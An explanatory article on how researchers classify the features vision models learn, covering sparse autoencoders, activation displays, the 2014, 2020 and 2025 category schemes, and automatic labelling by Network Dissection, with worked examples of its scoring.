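# Classifying the features that vision models learn: line, texture, colour, object, background, positional and polysemantic

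## What is being classified, and what the labeller sees

Feature classification sorts what a vision model has learned to detect into a short list of kinds: lines, textures, colours, objects, backgrounds, positions in the frame, and a few kinds for features that don't fit elsewhere. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Older schemes date from 2014 to 2020. The fullest scheme to date has eleven classes, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied it by hand to about 6,600 features, 200 from each layer of three models.

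A labeller sees a page of pictures to which the feature responds strongly, and chooses a class by judging those pictures rather than inspecting the feature directly.

### Layers, neurons and patches

A neural network for images is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms lists of numbers and passes the results to the next layer. Each entry in a list is a neuron (some papers write "unit"), and its value for a given input is its activation. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, every layer slides a set of small filters across the picture. The output is a grid with a list of numbers at each image position, one per filter. "Neuron" then means a whole channel, which is the output of one filter at all positions. InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, is the one researchers have analysed most thoroughly.

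A vision transformer (ViT) starts by cutting the image into square patches. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), for example, resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels and uses patches 16 pixels wide, which makes 256 patches. The model keeps one vector per patch, 1,024 numbers long in that paper, and every layer updates all of these vectors. It does so partly through attention, which lets each patch's vector take in information from the others. Deep in the network, the vector for a patch of floor may therefore hold information about a face elsewhere in the image. Many ViTs also keep one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

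### From neurons to features

Neurons are the obvious things to classify, but many are difficult to classify because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single kind of thing monosemantic.

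The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three things to represent. A cat face activates only the first neuron, foliage activates only the second, and a car front activates both about equally. The first neuron looks mixed when studied alone because it responds to both cats and cars, but the two neurons together distinguish all three things as long as only one appears at a time. A cat sitting in foliage would produce the same pattern as a car front. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, which makes such collisions rare. A feature in this sense is a direction in the layer's activation space, and a neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis.

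Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common features that never occur together, each calling for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts correctly when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. This holds for cross-entropy loss, but under squared error the advantage can disappear.

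A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to undo the mixing. The eleven-class scheme rests on a variant called TopK, which has two equations:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's activation vector for one patch, with $d$ numbers in it. The SAE subtracts a learned offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$, from $x$ and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has $f$ rows, one per feature. This gives $f$ scores. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives $z$. The $i$-th entry of $z$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The SAE reconstructs $x$ as $\hat{x}$ by adding up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its activation, and then adding back $b_{\text{pre}}$.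 Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset to make the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small.

Because $f$ is much larger than $d$, the SAE has room to separate features that had to share neurons. Gu and colleagues use a close variant that goes from 1,024 coordinates to 16,384 features, with $k$ = 32. The reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever it misses has no feature to classify. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepted an SAE only if its error stayed below 15% of the signal, by the paper's own measure.

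Two studies give some reason to trust the features. In a blind test, the same team shuffled neurons and SAE features together, drew 640 displays per layer, and rated each as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the field made the same kind of rating. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) took a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations and found that the SAE split it mainly into three features: one detector for each orientation, and a leftover that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity pressure, the leftover weakened and the two single-orientation detectors grew stronger, which suggests that the leftover was a flaw of the SAE.

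That is decent evidence that SAE features are more likely than neurons to represent a single concept. It doesn't show that every feature does, so a category scheme for SAE features still needs a polysemantic class. There is also no agreed measure of how cleanly a given feature represents one concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the standard interpretability measures for vision SAEs and found that they correlated neither with one another nor with the paper's own score of how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description of it.

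### Descriptions and classes

A description is free text that says what one feature responds to, such as "dog's nose". A class is a broader category picked from a fixed list. Under the eleven-class scheme, a dog's nose, a dog, the sky and the ground all count as "object". The class leaves out nearly everything specific to the feature, but it can sometimes be assigned when a good description can't be written. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that some features were very hard to put into words even though their top patches showed a clear pattern.

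Classification discards so much detail because nobody can take in 6,600 descriptions, whereas classes can be counted and the counts compared. *Summit* (2019), a paper on visualising what networks have learned, reports a common belief that early layers hold edges and textures while later ones hold parts and objects. Counting the classes in each layer lets us check this, and in the 2025 data colour and line features are concentrated in the early layers, while object features dominate later. The layer patterns were similar in all three models, although one had learned from labelled images, one (CLIP) from images paired with text, and one (DINOv2) from images alone. Sorting also turns up features worth studying separately, such as those for curves and for fixed positions in the frame, which the team found while going through the displays and then studied with separate tests.

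### What is on the page

The simplest display is a row of top-activating images, the few images in a large collection that the feature responds to most strongly. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for describing neurons automatically, crowd workers judged each description against the neuron's ten top-activating images.

Labelling a feature from whole images can work well enough deep in a network, but it can fail completely for early layers. One feature in the first layer of the supervised ViT detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid. It does not respond when the same corner straddles several patches. The evidence for such a feature may be one patch out of hundreds. Its top images might be a kitchen, a lorry and a birdcage, and a labeller who sees only the whole pictures will look for what those scenes have in common and find nothing.

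Displays for language models have long shown the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate a feature most strongly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does the same for vision models by showing the top-activating patches beside the images. Early features that had seemed uninterpretable then became readable, and the early layers scored higher than the middle ones in the blind ratings. The evidence for the benefit of showing patches is qualitative, because the paper gives examples but doesn't compare ratings of the same features with and without patches. Still, the corner feature makes the benefit hard to doubt. The size of the "uninterpretable" class therefore depends on the display. A survey of early layers that used only whole images would put many line and corner features in that class, and the result would look like a finding about the network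 rather than an effect of the display.

A heatmap shows the whole image with the responding patches tinted. The way it is drawn affects how well a judge can predict what activates the feature. Gu and colleagues showed a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the display for a feature and then two new, broadly similar images, and asked which would activate the feature more. Guessing gets 50%. The model was right 67.0% of the time with coloured contours around the active patches and 70.6% with a red-to-blue overlay, over 1,000 pairs. The gap could be larger or smaller for human labellers.

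A heatmap shows where a feature is active, but in a transformer the cause may lie elsewhere in the image because attention mixes information across patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the input patches that produced them. One feature, which they named "Despair", peaked on a patch of background floor but was caused by spilled pills. A labeller who relied on the heatmap would have written "floor". To check their tracing, they added patches to a blank image in order of supposed importance, and the traced patches restored the activation better than the most active patches did. By their manual count, such displaced features are rare before layer 9 of the CLIP model they used but make up about 14% of the 100 they inspected at layer 22. Heatmaps are therefore mostly reliable for labelling features in early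 layers, but less so in late ones.

Even a heatmap that highlights the right place can leave the class unclear, because one patch has both a colour and a texture. Gu and colleagues show a bird feature whose top images all have pale tail feathers, so the feature could represent the colour, the tail's pose, or birds in flight. The top images and the heatmap are not enough to tell which. When the researchers increased the feature's activation inside the model and rebuilt the image from the altered vectors, the tail brightened towards white, which indicates that the feature represents colour.

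The 2025 page also names the image class most associated with the feature and gives a "logit lens" reading, which lists the class names that the feature's direction would favour if it were fed straight into the model's final classifying step. Both help most in late layers. They can also mislead a labeller, since a feature for the colour green that responds most strongly to apples is shown with an object's name.

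Synthetic images are the last kind of evidence. In feature visualisation, an algorithm starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels until the feature responds as strongly as possible. Gorton uses this technique for InceptionV1 because it helps to isolate what activates a feature, whereas a photograph always contains other things too. The eleven-class team considered it but left it out, judging the results harder to interpret in ViTs than real top images.

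### The rest of the activation range

All of these displays show the feature at or near its maximum. Heatmaps are a slight exception because they also tint weaker patches, but the images are still chosen for their strongest patch. The labeller sees a handful of pictures out of many thousands, and none in which the feature is only moderately active.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking a description against the top inputs measures only recall, which is whether the described thing is present when the neuron responds most strongly. The check doesn't show whether the description holds at lower activations, or whether the described thing always activates the neuron. Classifying a feature from its top inputs has the same problem. For example, a feature's top ten images might all show dogs' noses, while the images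 in its middle range show any dark, round blob. Judged by its top images, the feature would be classed as an object, but over the whole range it is closer to a shape.

A feature's top images also depend on the image collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documented this problem earlier in language models, where some neurons' top sentences suggest different meanings in different collections of text. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in vision, described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They had found a CLIP feature for Brazilian imagery and looked for its equivalent in DINOv2. One DINOv2 feature fired on their Brazilian pictures, but its top images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, were lamps. They concluded that it was not a Brazil detector. A labeller who saw only the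 ImageNet images would have written "lamp" without knowing that the feature also fired on the Brazilian pictures.

Some researchers sample more widely. Gorton divides the range from zero to the feature's maximum into ten equal intervals and draws examples from each. For a language model, the raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked at the top 20 examples and random ones with lower activations, and aimed to call a feature interpretable only if the pattern held across all of them. Gu and colleagues added the images with the lowest activations to the top ones, and their language-model judge improved by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points in all eight combinations of dataset and model. However, the added images show the feature when it is inactive, so the judge still sees no examples from the middle of the range.

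Covering the whole range by hand is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that checking one description of one neuron against every image in a dataset, with three raters per image, costs about $600. They cut the cost of their own study from $108,000 to $720, mostly by showing raters mainly the most informative images. They chose these by combining the neuron's activation with a cheap model's estimate of whether the described thing was in the image.

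## Category schemes applied by people

The classes a team chooses depend largely on what it wants to find out. In 2014 a team wanted to know whether a network that learns to recognise scenes also learns about objects, so it ranked its classes from simple lines and colours up to whole scenes. In 2020 another group needed shared names for about a thousand neurons its members were studying, and it made many small families. The eleven-class team wanted to follow features through every layer of a vision transformer, so it needed few enough classes to count the features in each, and classes broad enough to suit both the first layer and the last.

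### Six levels, from lines to scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two convolutional networks of the same design. One was trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The other was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in them. The researchers deleted objects from pictures of bedrooms one at a time, each time removing the one that lowered the scene network's score least, until the network no longer classified the picture correctly. In 87% of cases, the bed was among the last objects left. This suggested that some units in the network detected beds and other objects, and the researchers used crowd workers to check.

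The workers saw only the part of each image that a unit responds to, so they did not have to guess which part of the scene to look at. To find this region, the researchers took the images that activated the unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a small square in a different place in every copy. A large change in activation meant that the covered spot mattered to the unit. The researchers centred the maps of these changes on the point of strongest response and averaged them to get the region that the unit uses. In the deepest convolutional stage of the scene network, this region was about 72 pixels across, although the architecture would allow 195.

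Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 60 of these cut-down images for each unit. They named the theme in their own words, for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". They marked the images that didn't fit it. Then they put the theme into one of six groups:

- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood or a square grid
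- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or a leg
- objects, such as a car or a person
- scenes, such as a kitchen or a corridor

Zhou and colleagues wanted workers with no stake in the answer, and gave them no word list because a fixed vocabulary might have hidden interesting themes. To catch careless work, they included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker could not submit the task without marking all three as misfits. This stops workers who click through without looking, but not those who look carefully and name too broad a theme.

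The marks also gave each unit a score:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{images that fit the named theme}}{\text{images shown}}$$

If a worker writes "lamp" and marks 12 of the 60 images as misfits, the precision is 48/60, or 80%. The researchers counted a unit towards one of the six groups only if its precision was above 75%, which allows at most 14 misfits. About 60% of the units in each layer passed.

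This score depends on the worker's choice of theme as well as on the unit. A unit that responds to dogs and a few other animals might fail as "dog" and pass as "animal", and each example printed in the paper shows only one worker's theme. The cut-off also takes the place of a polysemantic class, because a unit that responds equally to cats and cars would score about 50% under the theme "cat" and be excluded. The six groups therefore need no category for mixed or unclear units, but the counts cover only the units that people found easy to name.

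The free-text themes were more specific than the group "objects". The researchers matched the themes by hand to the object names in a fully annotated image database to find out which particular objects the scene network had learned to detect.

### Families of similar neurons

The 2020 scheme covers the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The researchers noticed that many neurons come in sets, for instance a dozen that detect the same pattern at different angles or in different colours. They sorted the neurons into these sets, which they called families, and used the family names to divide up the work of explaining the network. They compared this to Mendeleev arranging the chemical elements before anyone had a theory to explain the arrangement.

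The families are much narrower than the 2014 groups. In the first layer, most neurons are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle and in one exact position. The second layer has complex Gabors, which respond to an edge at one angle regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. The third layer has detectors for lines, tiny curves, corners and several kinds of texture. The fourth has detectors for small circles and triangles, black-and-white detectors, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. The fifth has detectors for object boundaries, spirals and parting fur, and crude detectors for very small heads.

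The researchers classified the features themselves, using synthetic images from feature visualisation and the network's weights as well as the top images. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the neurons in the next layer, and they sometimes changed how a feature was classified. They show that the boundary detectors, which look like edge or curve detectors in the images, combine several cues, including input from the previous layer's high-low frequency detectors, and respond to a change in colour or detail in either direction. Nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour detectors. It is active when none of them is, so it detects the absence of colour.

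Gathering this kind of evidence takes time, and the researchers said they had spent it unevenly. Some neurons later got a whole article, while others got only a few minutes of study. They suspected that some families were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or low-confidence guesses. The researchers could not classify some neurons in the fifth layer, which seemed to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things. They ended by asking whether the families reflect real clusters among features, or whether the taxonomy is helpful to people but otherwise somewhat arbitrary.

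Four years later Gorton tried to answer this for the fifth layer without sorting anything by hand. The method in Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, is a variant of the SAE. Each image comes in 32 versions, made of 16 rotations and their mirror images. The SAE receives the layer's activations for the original image only, and has to reconstruct the activations for all 32 versions. A feature's vector therefore has 32 blocks, and rotating or flipping the picture amounts to rearranging the blocks. The similarity of two features $i$ and $j$ is

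$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos\big(f_i,\, g(f_j)\big)$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their vectors and $G$ is the set of 32 rotations and reflections. Two detectors for the same curve at different angles may have quite different vectors, but one of the rearrangements lines them up and $S_{ij}$ comes out close to 1.

When Gorton plotted the features on a two-dimensional map using this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the hand-made families. The features of a standard SAE on the same layer separated less clearly. This is some evidence that the families are more than a convenient way to sort features. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because $S_{ij}$ ignores orientation by design, while Gorton compared the standard SAE's features by plain cosine similarity. Some of the clearer separation must therefore come from the measure. The measure also favours families whose members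 are rotated copies of one another, so it is a weaker test of families without that structure.

One cluster, which Gorton labelled "divots and corners", runs smoothly from curved features to angular ones, so there is no obvious place for a category scheme to separate curves from corners.

### Eleven classes for every layer

The 2025 scheme returns to a short list. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* defines its classes by what a labeller finds among a feature's top-activating patches and images:

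- Line: the patches contain a straight or curved line.
- Shape: the patches contain a clear geometric figure, such as a circle or a rectangle.
- Colour: the patches share a colour, contain a sudden change from one colour to another, or have some other colour property in common.
- Texture: the same texture or repeating pattern keeps coming up.
- Semantic: the images share a high-level idea, even if no single word covers it.
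- Object: the images share a concrete thing that one can identify, whether a whole, a part or a stretch of ground.
- Background: the feature covers everything in the image except the main object.
- Positional: the feature picks out the same place in the frame, whatever the picture shows.
- Miscellaneous: the patches clearly look alike in some way, but it matches none of the classes above.
- Polysemantic: the patches or images fall into separate groups, each with its own visual or semantic theme.
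- Uninterpretable: neither the patches nor the images have anything recognisable in common.

The team wrote a description of each feature and chose its class, then reviewed the labels repeatedly and checked one another's work. The students from the blind test did not help choose the classes.

The paper states that such sorting is subjective and that two researchers may interpret the same feature differently. To address this, the team used written definitions and cross-checked their labels. Cross-checking can correct mistakes and make a team's labelling more consistent, but it doesn't record how often the labellers initially disagreed. The paper reports no agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell from it whether a second team using the same definitions would produce the same labels.

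The definitions also give no order of precedence for a feature that fits two of them. Such overlaps are likely to be common, because the classes describe different aspects of a feature. Line, shape, colour and texture describe how a patch looks, object and semantic describe what it depicts, and background and positional describe where in the image the feature is active. The three residual classes describe how well the labeller could make sense of the display. The paper's explanation of how the supervised ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple includes a feature for round fruits, which fits both "shape" and "object". The paper also describes a DINOv2 feature for background at the top and bottom of the picture, which fits "background" and comes close to "positional".

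Patch size also complicates classification, because the definitions of "line" and "shape" both refer to what appears within a patch. In the supervised ViT, a patch is only 16 pixels wide. A small circle fits inside one patch and counts as a shape, while a large circle crosses many patches, each containing only a short arc that counts as a "line". Two features that both respond to circles could therefore end up in different classes because of the circles' size.

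### Sorting by use and by reach

All three schemes sort mainly by what a feature responds to. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) started instead from what features are used for in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and looked at three tasks: naming what is in an image, outlining the objects (segmentation) and estimating depth. A linear readout, a weighted sum of the model's activations, performs each task. A feature's importance to a task is its average activation multiplied by the weight the readout gives to its direction.

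Among the most important features for naming images, the researchers kept finding a type they call "Elsewhere". An Elsewhere feature for rabbits is active all over the picture except on the rabbit, and it stops being active if someone removes the rabbit. Segmentation relied on border features, which are active along the outlines of objects. To sort the depth features, the researchers removed particular cues from images, for example by blurring away the shadows, and recorded which features changed. They found three families of features, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and abrupt changes in fine detail. They add that this list is not complete, since some depth features mix several cues.

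The same study also sorted features by where they are active. Some fire only in a narrow part of the frame, such as the left edge. One fires only on the class token. Hundreds fire only on registers, which are extra vectors that this version of DINOv2 processes alongside the patches. These register-only features track properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. They are hard to place in the eleven-class scheme, which was used on a DINOv2 model that also had registers, because they have no top-activating patches to show. A labeller would have to work from whole images, and would probably choose "semantic" or "miscellaneous".

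Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a label such as "dog" leaves open whether a feature depends on the whole animal or only on a bit of fur. They measure this with what they call a contextual dependency score. For each feature they take its five top images and cut two crops from each, with the second crop shifted by one patch across and one patch down. Most of the picture appears in both crops, pixel for pixel, but its surroundings and its position in the frame differ slightly. They record where the feature is active within the shared part and compare the two maps:

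$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\; M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

Here $M^{(m)}_{j,1}$ and $M^{(m)}_{j,2}$ are the activation maps of feature $j$ in the two crops of image $m$, each scaled to sum to 1. EMD is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid and $k$ is 5. A feature that stays on the same bit of fur scores 0. A feature whose activation all moves from one corner of the shared part to the opposite corner scores just under 1.

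In the last layer of three CLIP models, most features had low scores and the rest formed separate peaks at higher scores, so the researchers divided them into a local and a global group. The score measures how far a feature's activation moves when the surroundings change, which the researchers interpret as the breadth of evidence behind the feature. To support this interpretation, they removed each group in turn from CLIP's activations and tested what the remaining features could do. Local features mainly carried fine spatial detail, and global ones carried the overall structure of the scene.

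The meaning of a class depends on the question it is used to answer. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies SAEs outside ordinary image recognition, to location encoders, which are models that turn a place on the map into a vector. It finds features for one kind of sight in one region, for a mixture of sights in one region, and for a visual pattern that recurs over a wider area. One of the mixed features responds to farmland and deserts in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. The paper calls this feature polysemantic, which is right if features are classified by what the pictures show, but it has a single meaning if they are classified by geography.

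### What makes a scheme good

A scheme should be exhaustive, exclusive, decidable from the display and useful for prediction. No scheme so far does well on all four.

Exhaustiveness is the easiest to achieve, because a scheme only needs a class for leftovers. The eleven-class scheme puts them under "uninterpretable". Zhou and colleagues had six groups and no class for leftovers, so before counting they removed the units that didn't fit. The 2020 survey left some neurons outside its families. In practice, the results need to show the leftovers, because otherwise a network's features look easier to classify than they are.

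Exclusiveness means that each feature belongs to only one class. Without it, the counts depend on the labeller's habits. Suppose that, of 100 features, 20 fit only "background", 5 fit only "positional" and 10 fit both. A labeller who checks for position first will count 15 positional features and 20 background ones, while one who checks for background first will count 5 and 30, though both have followed the definitions. A written order of precedence would fix this, though the order itself would be a matter of choice. Labellers could also give a feature several labels, or answer separate questions about it. The local and global groups of Ro and colleagues work like this, because a feature can be both "dog" and "local".

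Some distinctions are clear in principle, but labellers can't make them from the display they are given. An Elsewhere feature and an ordinary background feature both activate around the main object, and telling them apart requires removing the object to see whether the activation goes away. Similarly, the InceptionV1 researchers needed weights to recognise boundary detectors, and computing the contextual dependency score requires shifted crops. A scheme for thousands of features can't rely on such tests for each one, so it has to merge the classes that labellers can't distinguish or add better evidence to the display. Zhou and colleagues improved the evidence by cutting images down to the responding region.

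The last property, usefulness for prediction, helps distinguish classes that reflect something about the network from those that only sort its features. A class is useful for prediction if we can use it to predict something that the labeller did not use in assigning it. Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors meet this test well, because the InceptionV1 researchers found them in the first layer of every vision model they looked at. Gorton found that a line feature gives the same pattern of response after half a turn of the picture, whereas a curve feature needs a full turn. A labeller need not have measured this difference to tell lines from curves. The 2025 scheme puts lines and curves in one class, so the difference cannot be predicted from its class label alone.

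Broad classes are quicker to assign and easier to compare between layers than narrow families, but they tend to predict less about each member. Plotting the early families of InceptionV1 across a whole transformer would not be useful, because a family such as "complex Gabor" would be empty in most layers. But classifying a feature as an "object" feature gives little information about how the network computes it.

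### Moving between the schemes

The table matches classes across the three schemes by their definitions and examples. The teams labelled different networks, so the table shows where a feature would probably go under each scheme, and individual features may well be classed differently.

| Eleven classes, 2025 | Six groups, 2014 | InceptionV1 families, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Simple elements and colours | Gabor filters, complex Gabors, lines, curves |
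| Shape | Simple elements and colours | Small circles, triangles, spirals |
| Colour | Simple elements and colours | Colour contrast, black and white |
| Texture | Materials and textures | Hatching, high- and low-frequency textures, fur |
| Object | Objects; object parts; most regions and surfaces | Eyes, very small heads |
| Semantic | Scenes, at least in part | No counterpart |
| Background | No counterpart | No counterpart |
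| Positional | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Miscellaneous | No counterpart; the worker had to choose one of the six | High-low frequency detectors, perhaps object boundaries |
| Polysemantic | No group; mostly below the 75% cut-off | Neurons outside the neat families |
| Uninterpretable | No group; mostly below the 75% cut-off | Neurons outside the neat families |

The 2025 scheme splits the lowest of the six 2014 groups into three classes, so its labels can show whether colour features appear in earlier layers than line features, which the 2014 labels can't. It also merges "object parts" and "objects", so a dog and its nose have the same label. Finding out whether parts come before whole objects would therefore require the 2014 labels or the descriptions.

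The 2025 definitions have no "regions and surfaces" class. Road and grass are close to "ground", which is defined as an object, although many people would call it background. Grass could also count as a texture. "Scenes" has no exact equivalent either, and a feature for kitchens would most likely go under "semantic". The lack of a scene class may be a drawback for late layers. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), a tool for inspecting vision-language models, informally groups CLIP's features by depth and describes those in the late layers as scene-level.

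The older schemes have no "positional" category, probably because of how the networks are designed. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so position has little direct influence on its neurons. A vision transformer adds a position code to every patch, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* attributes the positional features to these codes.

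Counts from 2014 and 2025 can be compared only after merging classes in both schemes. Lines, shapes and colours together match "simple elements and colours", and texture roughly matches "materials and textures". Objects, parts and regions can form a third group, although the placement of grass and similar surfaces is uncertain. The totals also need adjusting, because the 2014 percentages exclude units below the cut-off, while the 2025 scheme counts such features in its residual classes. If 60% of a layer's units passed the cut-off and 30% of those were object detectors, only 18% of all the layer's units would be confirmed object detectors, and this is the figure to compare with a 2025 percentage.

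## Assigning classes automatically

All three hand-made schemes need a person to look at every feature, which limits how many networks anyone can survey. Automatic methods instead record how strongly a feature responds to each of many pictures, then find the concept whose presence in those pictures best matches the responses. This gives the feature a label of a word or phrase, but the label identifies a class only if somebody has sorted the available labels into classes.

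### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first automatic scheme. It relies on Broden, a collection of images the researchers assembled from five existing datasets. Broden's labels fall into six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

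The procedure for one unit of a convolutional network is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, filling in the gaps by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
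5. Compare the mask with the pixels that carry each concept's label, $L_c(x)$, using the score below.
6. Keep the concept with the highest score, provided that it is above 0.04. The concept's category is the unit's class.

The score is called intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, so images without texture labels, for example, don't lower a unit's score for a texture concept.

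Take an invented dataset of 100 images with 10,000 pixels each, a million pixels in all. The mask covers the top 0.5%, or 5,000 pixels. Of these, 4,500 are black, 2,000 lie on dogs and 800 lie on legs. The whole dataset has 90,000 black pixels, 20,000 dog pixels and 6,000 leg pixels. The scores are:

- black: 4,500 / (5,000 + 90,000 − 4,500) = 0.050
- dog: 2,000 / (5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000) = 0.087
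- leg: 800 / (5,000 + 6,000 − 800) = 0.078

All three pass the cut-off and "dog" scores highest, so the unit gets the class "object". A person would probably label the unit "black", because 90% of its strongest response falls on black pixels and only 40% on dogs.

Black scores low because it is common. The mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers a share $s$ of them can't score above $0.005/s$, even if the whole mask falls on it. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can therefore never reach 0.04. Each pixel has one of Broden's eleven colours, so a colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average, and a perfect detector for a colour of that size would score only 0.055. A colour unit can easily end up with no label, or with the name of an object that often has that colour.

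Even so, the labels do depend on what the units do. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of them that together carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If the method assigned labels regardless of what a unit does, the number would have stayed about the same.

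### How the labels compared with people's

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the work, compared the automatic labels with phrases written by crowd workers. Three workers described each AlexNet unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident in if the workers disagreed, and asked raters whether it was valid. Units whose phrase passed counted as interpretable, and they made up 59% of the first layer and 76% of the fifth.

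For each interpretable unit, raters then saw a phrase and fifteen images, with the regions that activated the unit highlighted. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions, without knowing whether a person or the algorithm had produced it. The table gives the share of "yes" votes by layer.

| Units and source of the phrase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, people | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
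| All, automatic | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Colour, people | 92% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 100% |
| Colour, automatic | 44% | 53% | 55% | 42% | 67% |
| Texture, people | 68% | 81% | 83% | 81% | 96% |
| Texture, automatic | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |
| Object, people | 50% | 68% | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| Object, automatic | 0% | 59% | 57% | 65% | 75% |

People's phrases won the most approval in the fifth layer. The paper concludes that textures are especially hard for people to label, but its numbers support this only for the first layer. In the other layers, people's phrases for texture units did about as well as their phrases for all units, or better. (The first-layer figures for objects rest on two units.)

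The automatic labels scored lower than people's phrases in every layer, and the gap was largest for textures in the fifth, at 39% against 96%. Scenes in the fifth layer were one of the few exceptions, where the automatic labels scored 86% and people's phrases 81%, over 21 units.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because it included only units for which raters had already approved a human phrase. It excluded any unit for which the algorithm found a good label but the workers did not.

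The raters also judged descriptions rather than classes, and two descriptions that both suit the pictures can belong to different classes. For one unit in the fourth layer, the algorithm's label was "crosswalk" (an object) and the human phrase was "horizontal lines" (a line). For another, the algorithm chose "chequered" (a texture) where people had written "windows" (an object). A rater could reasonably accept all four phrases. The paper doesn't report how often the algorithm and the people agreed on the class.

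### The vocabulary objection

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorts the model's early neurons into families and compares the results with Network Dissection's. Many units in the fifth layer looked to the researchers like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection matched them weakly to something else, often an object that such an early layer seemed unlikely to detect. One unit's best match was "cat", although it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

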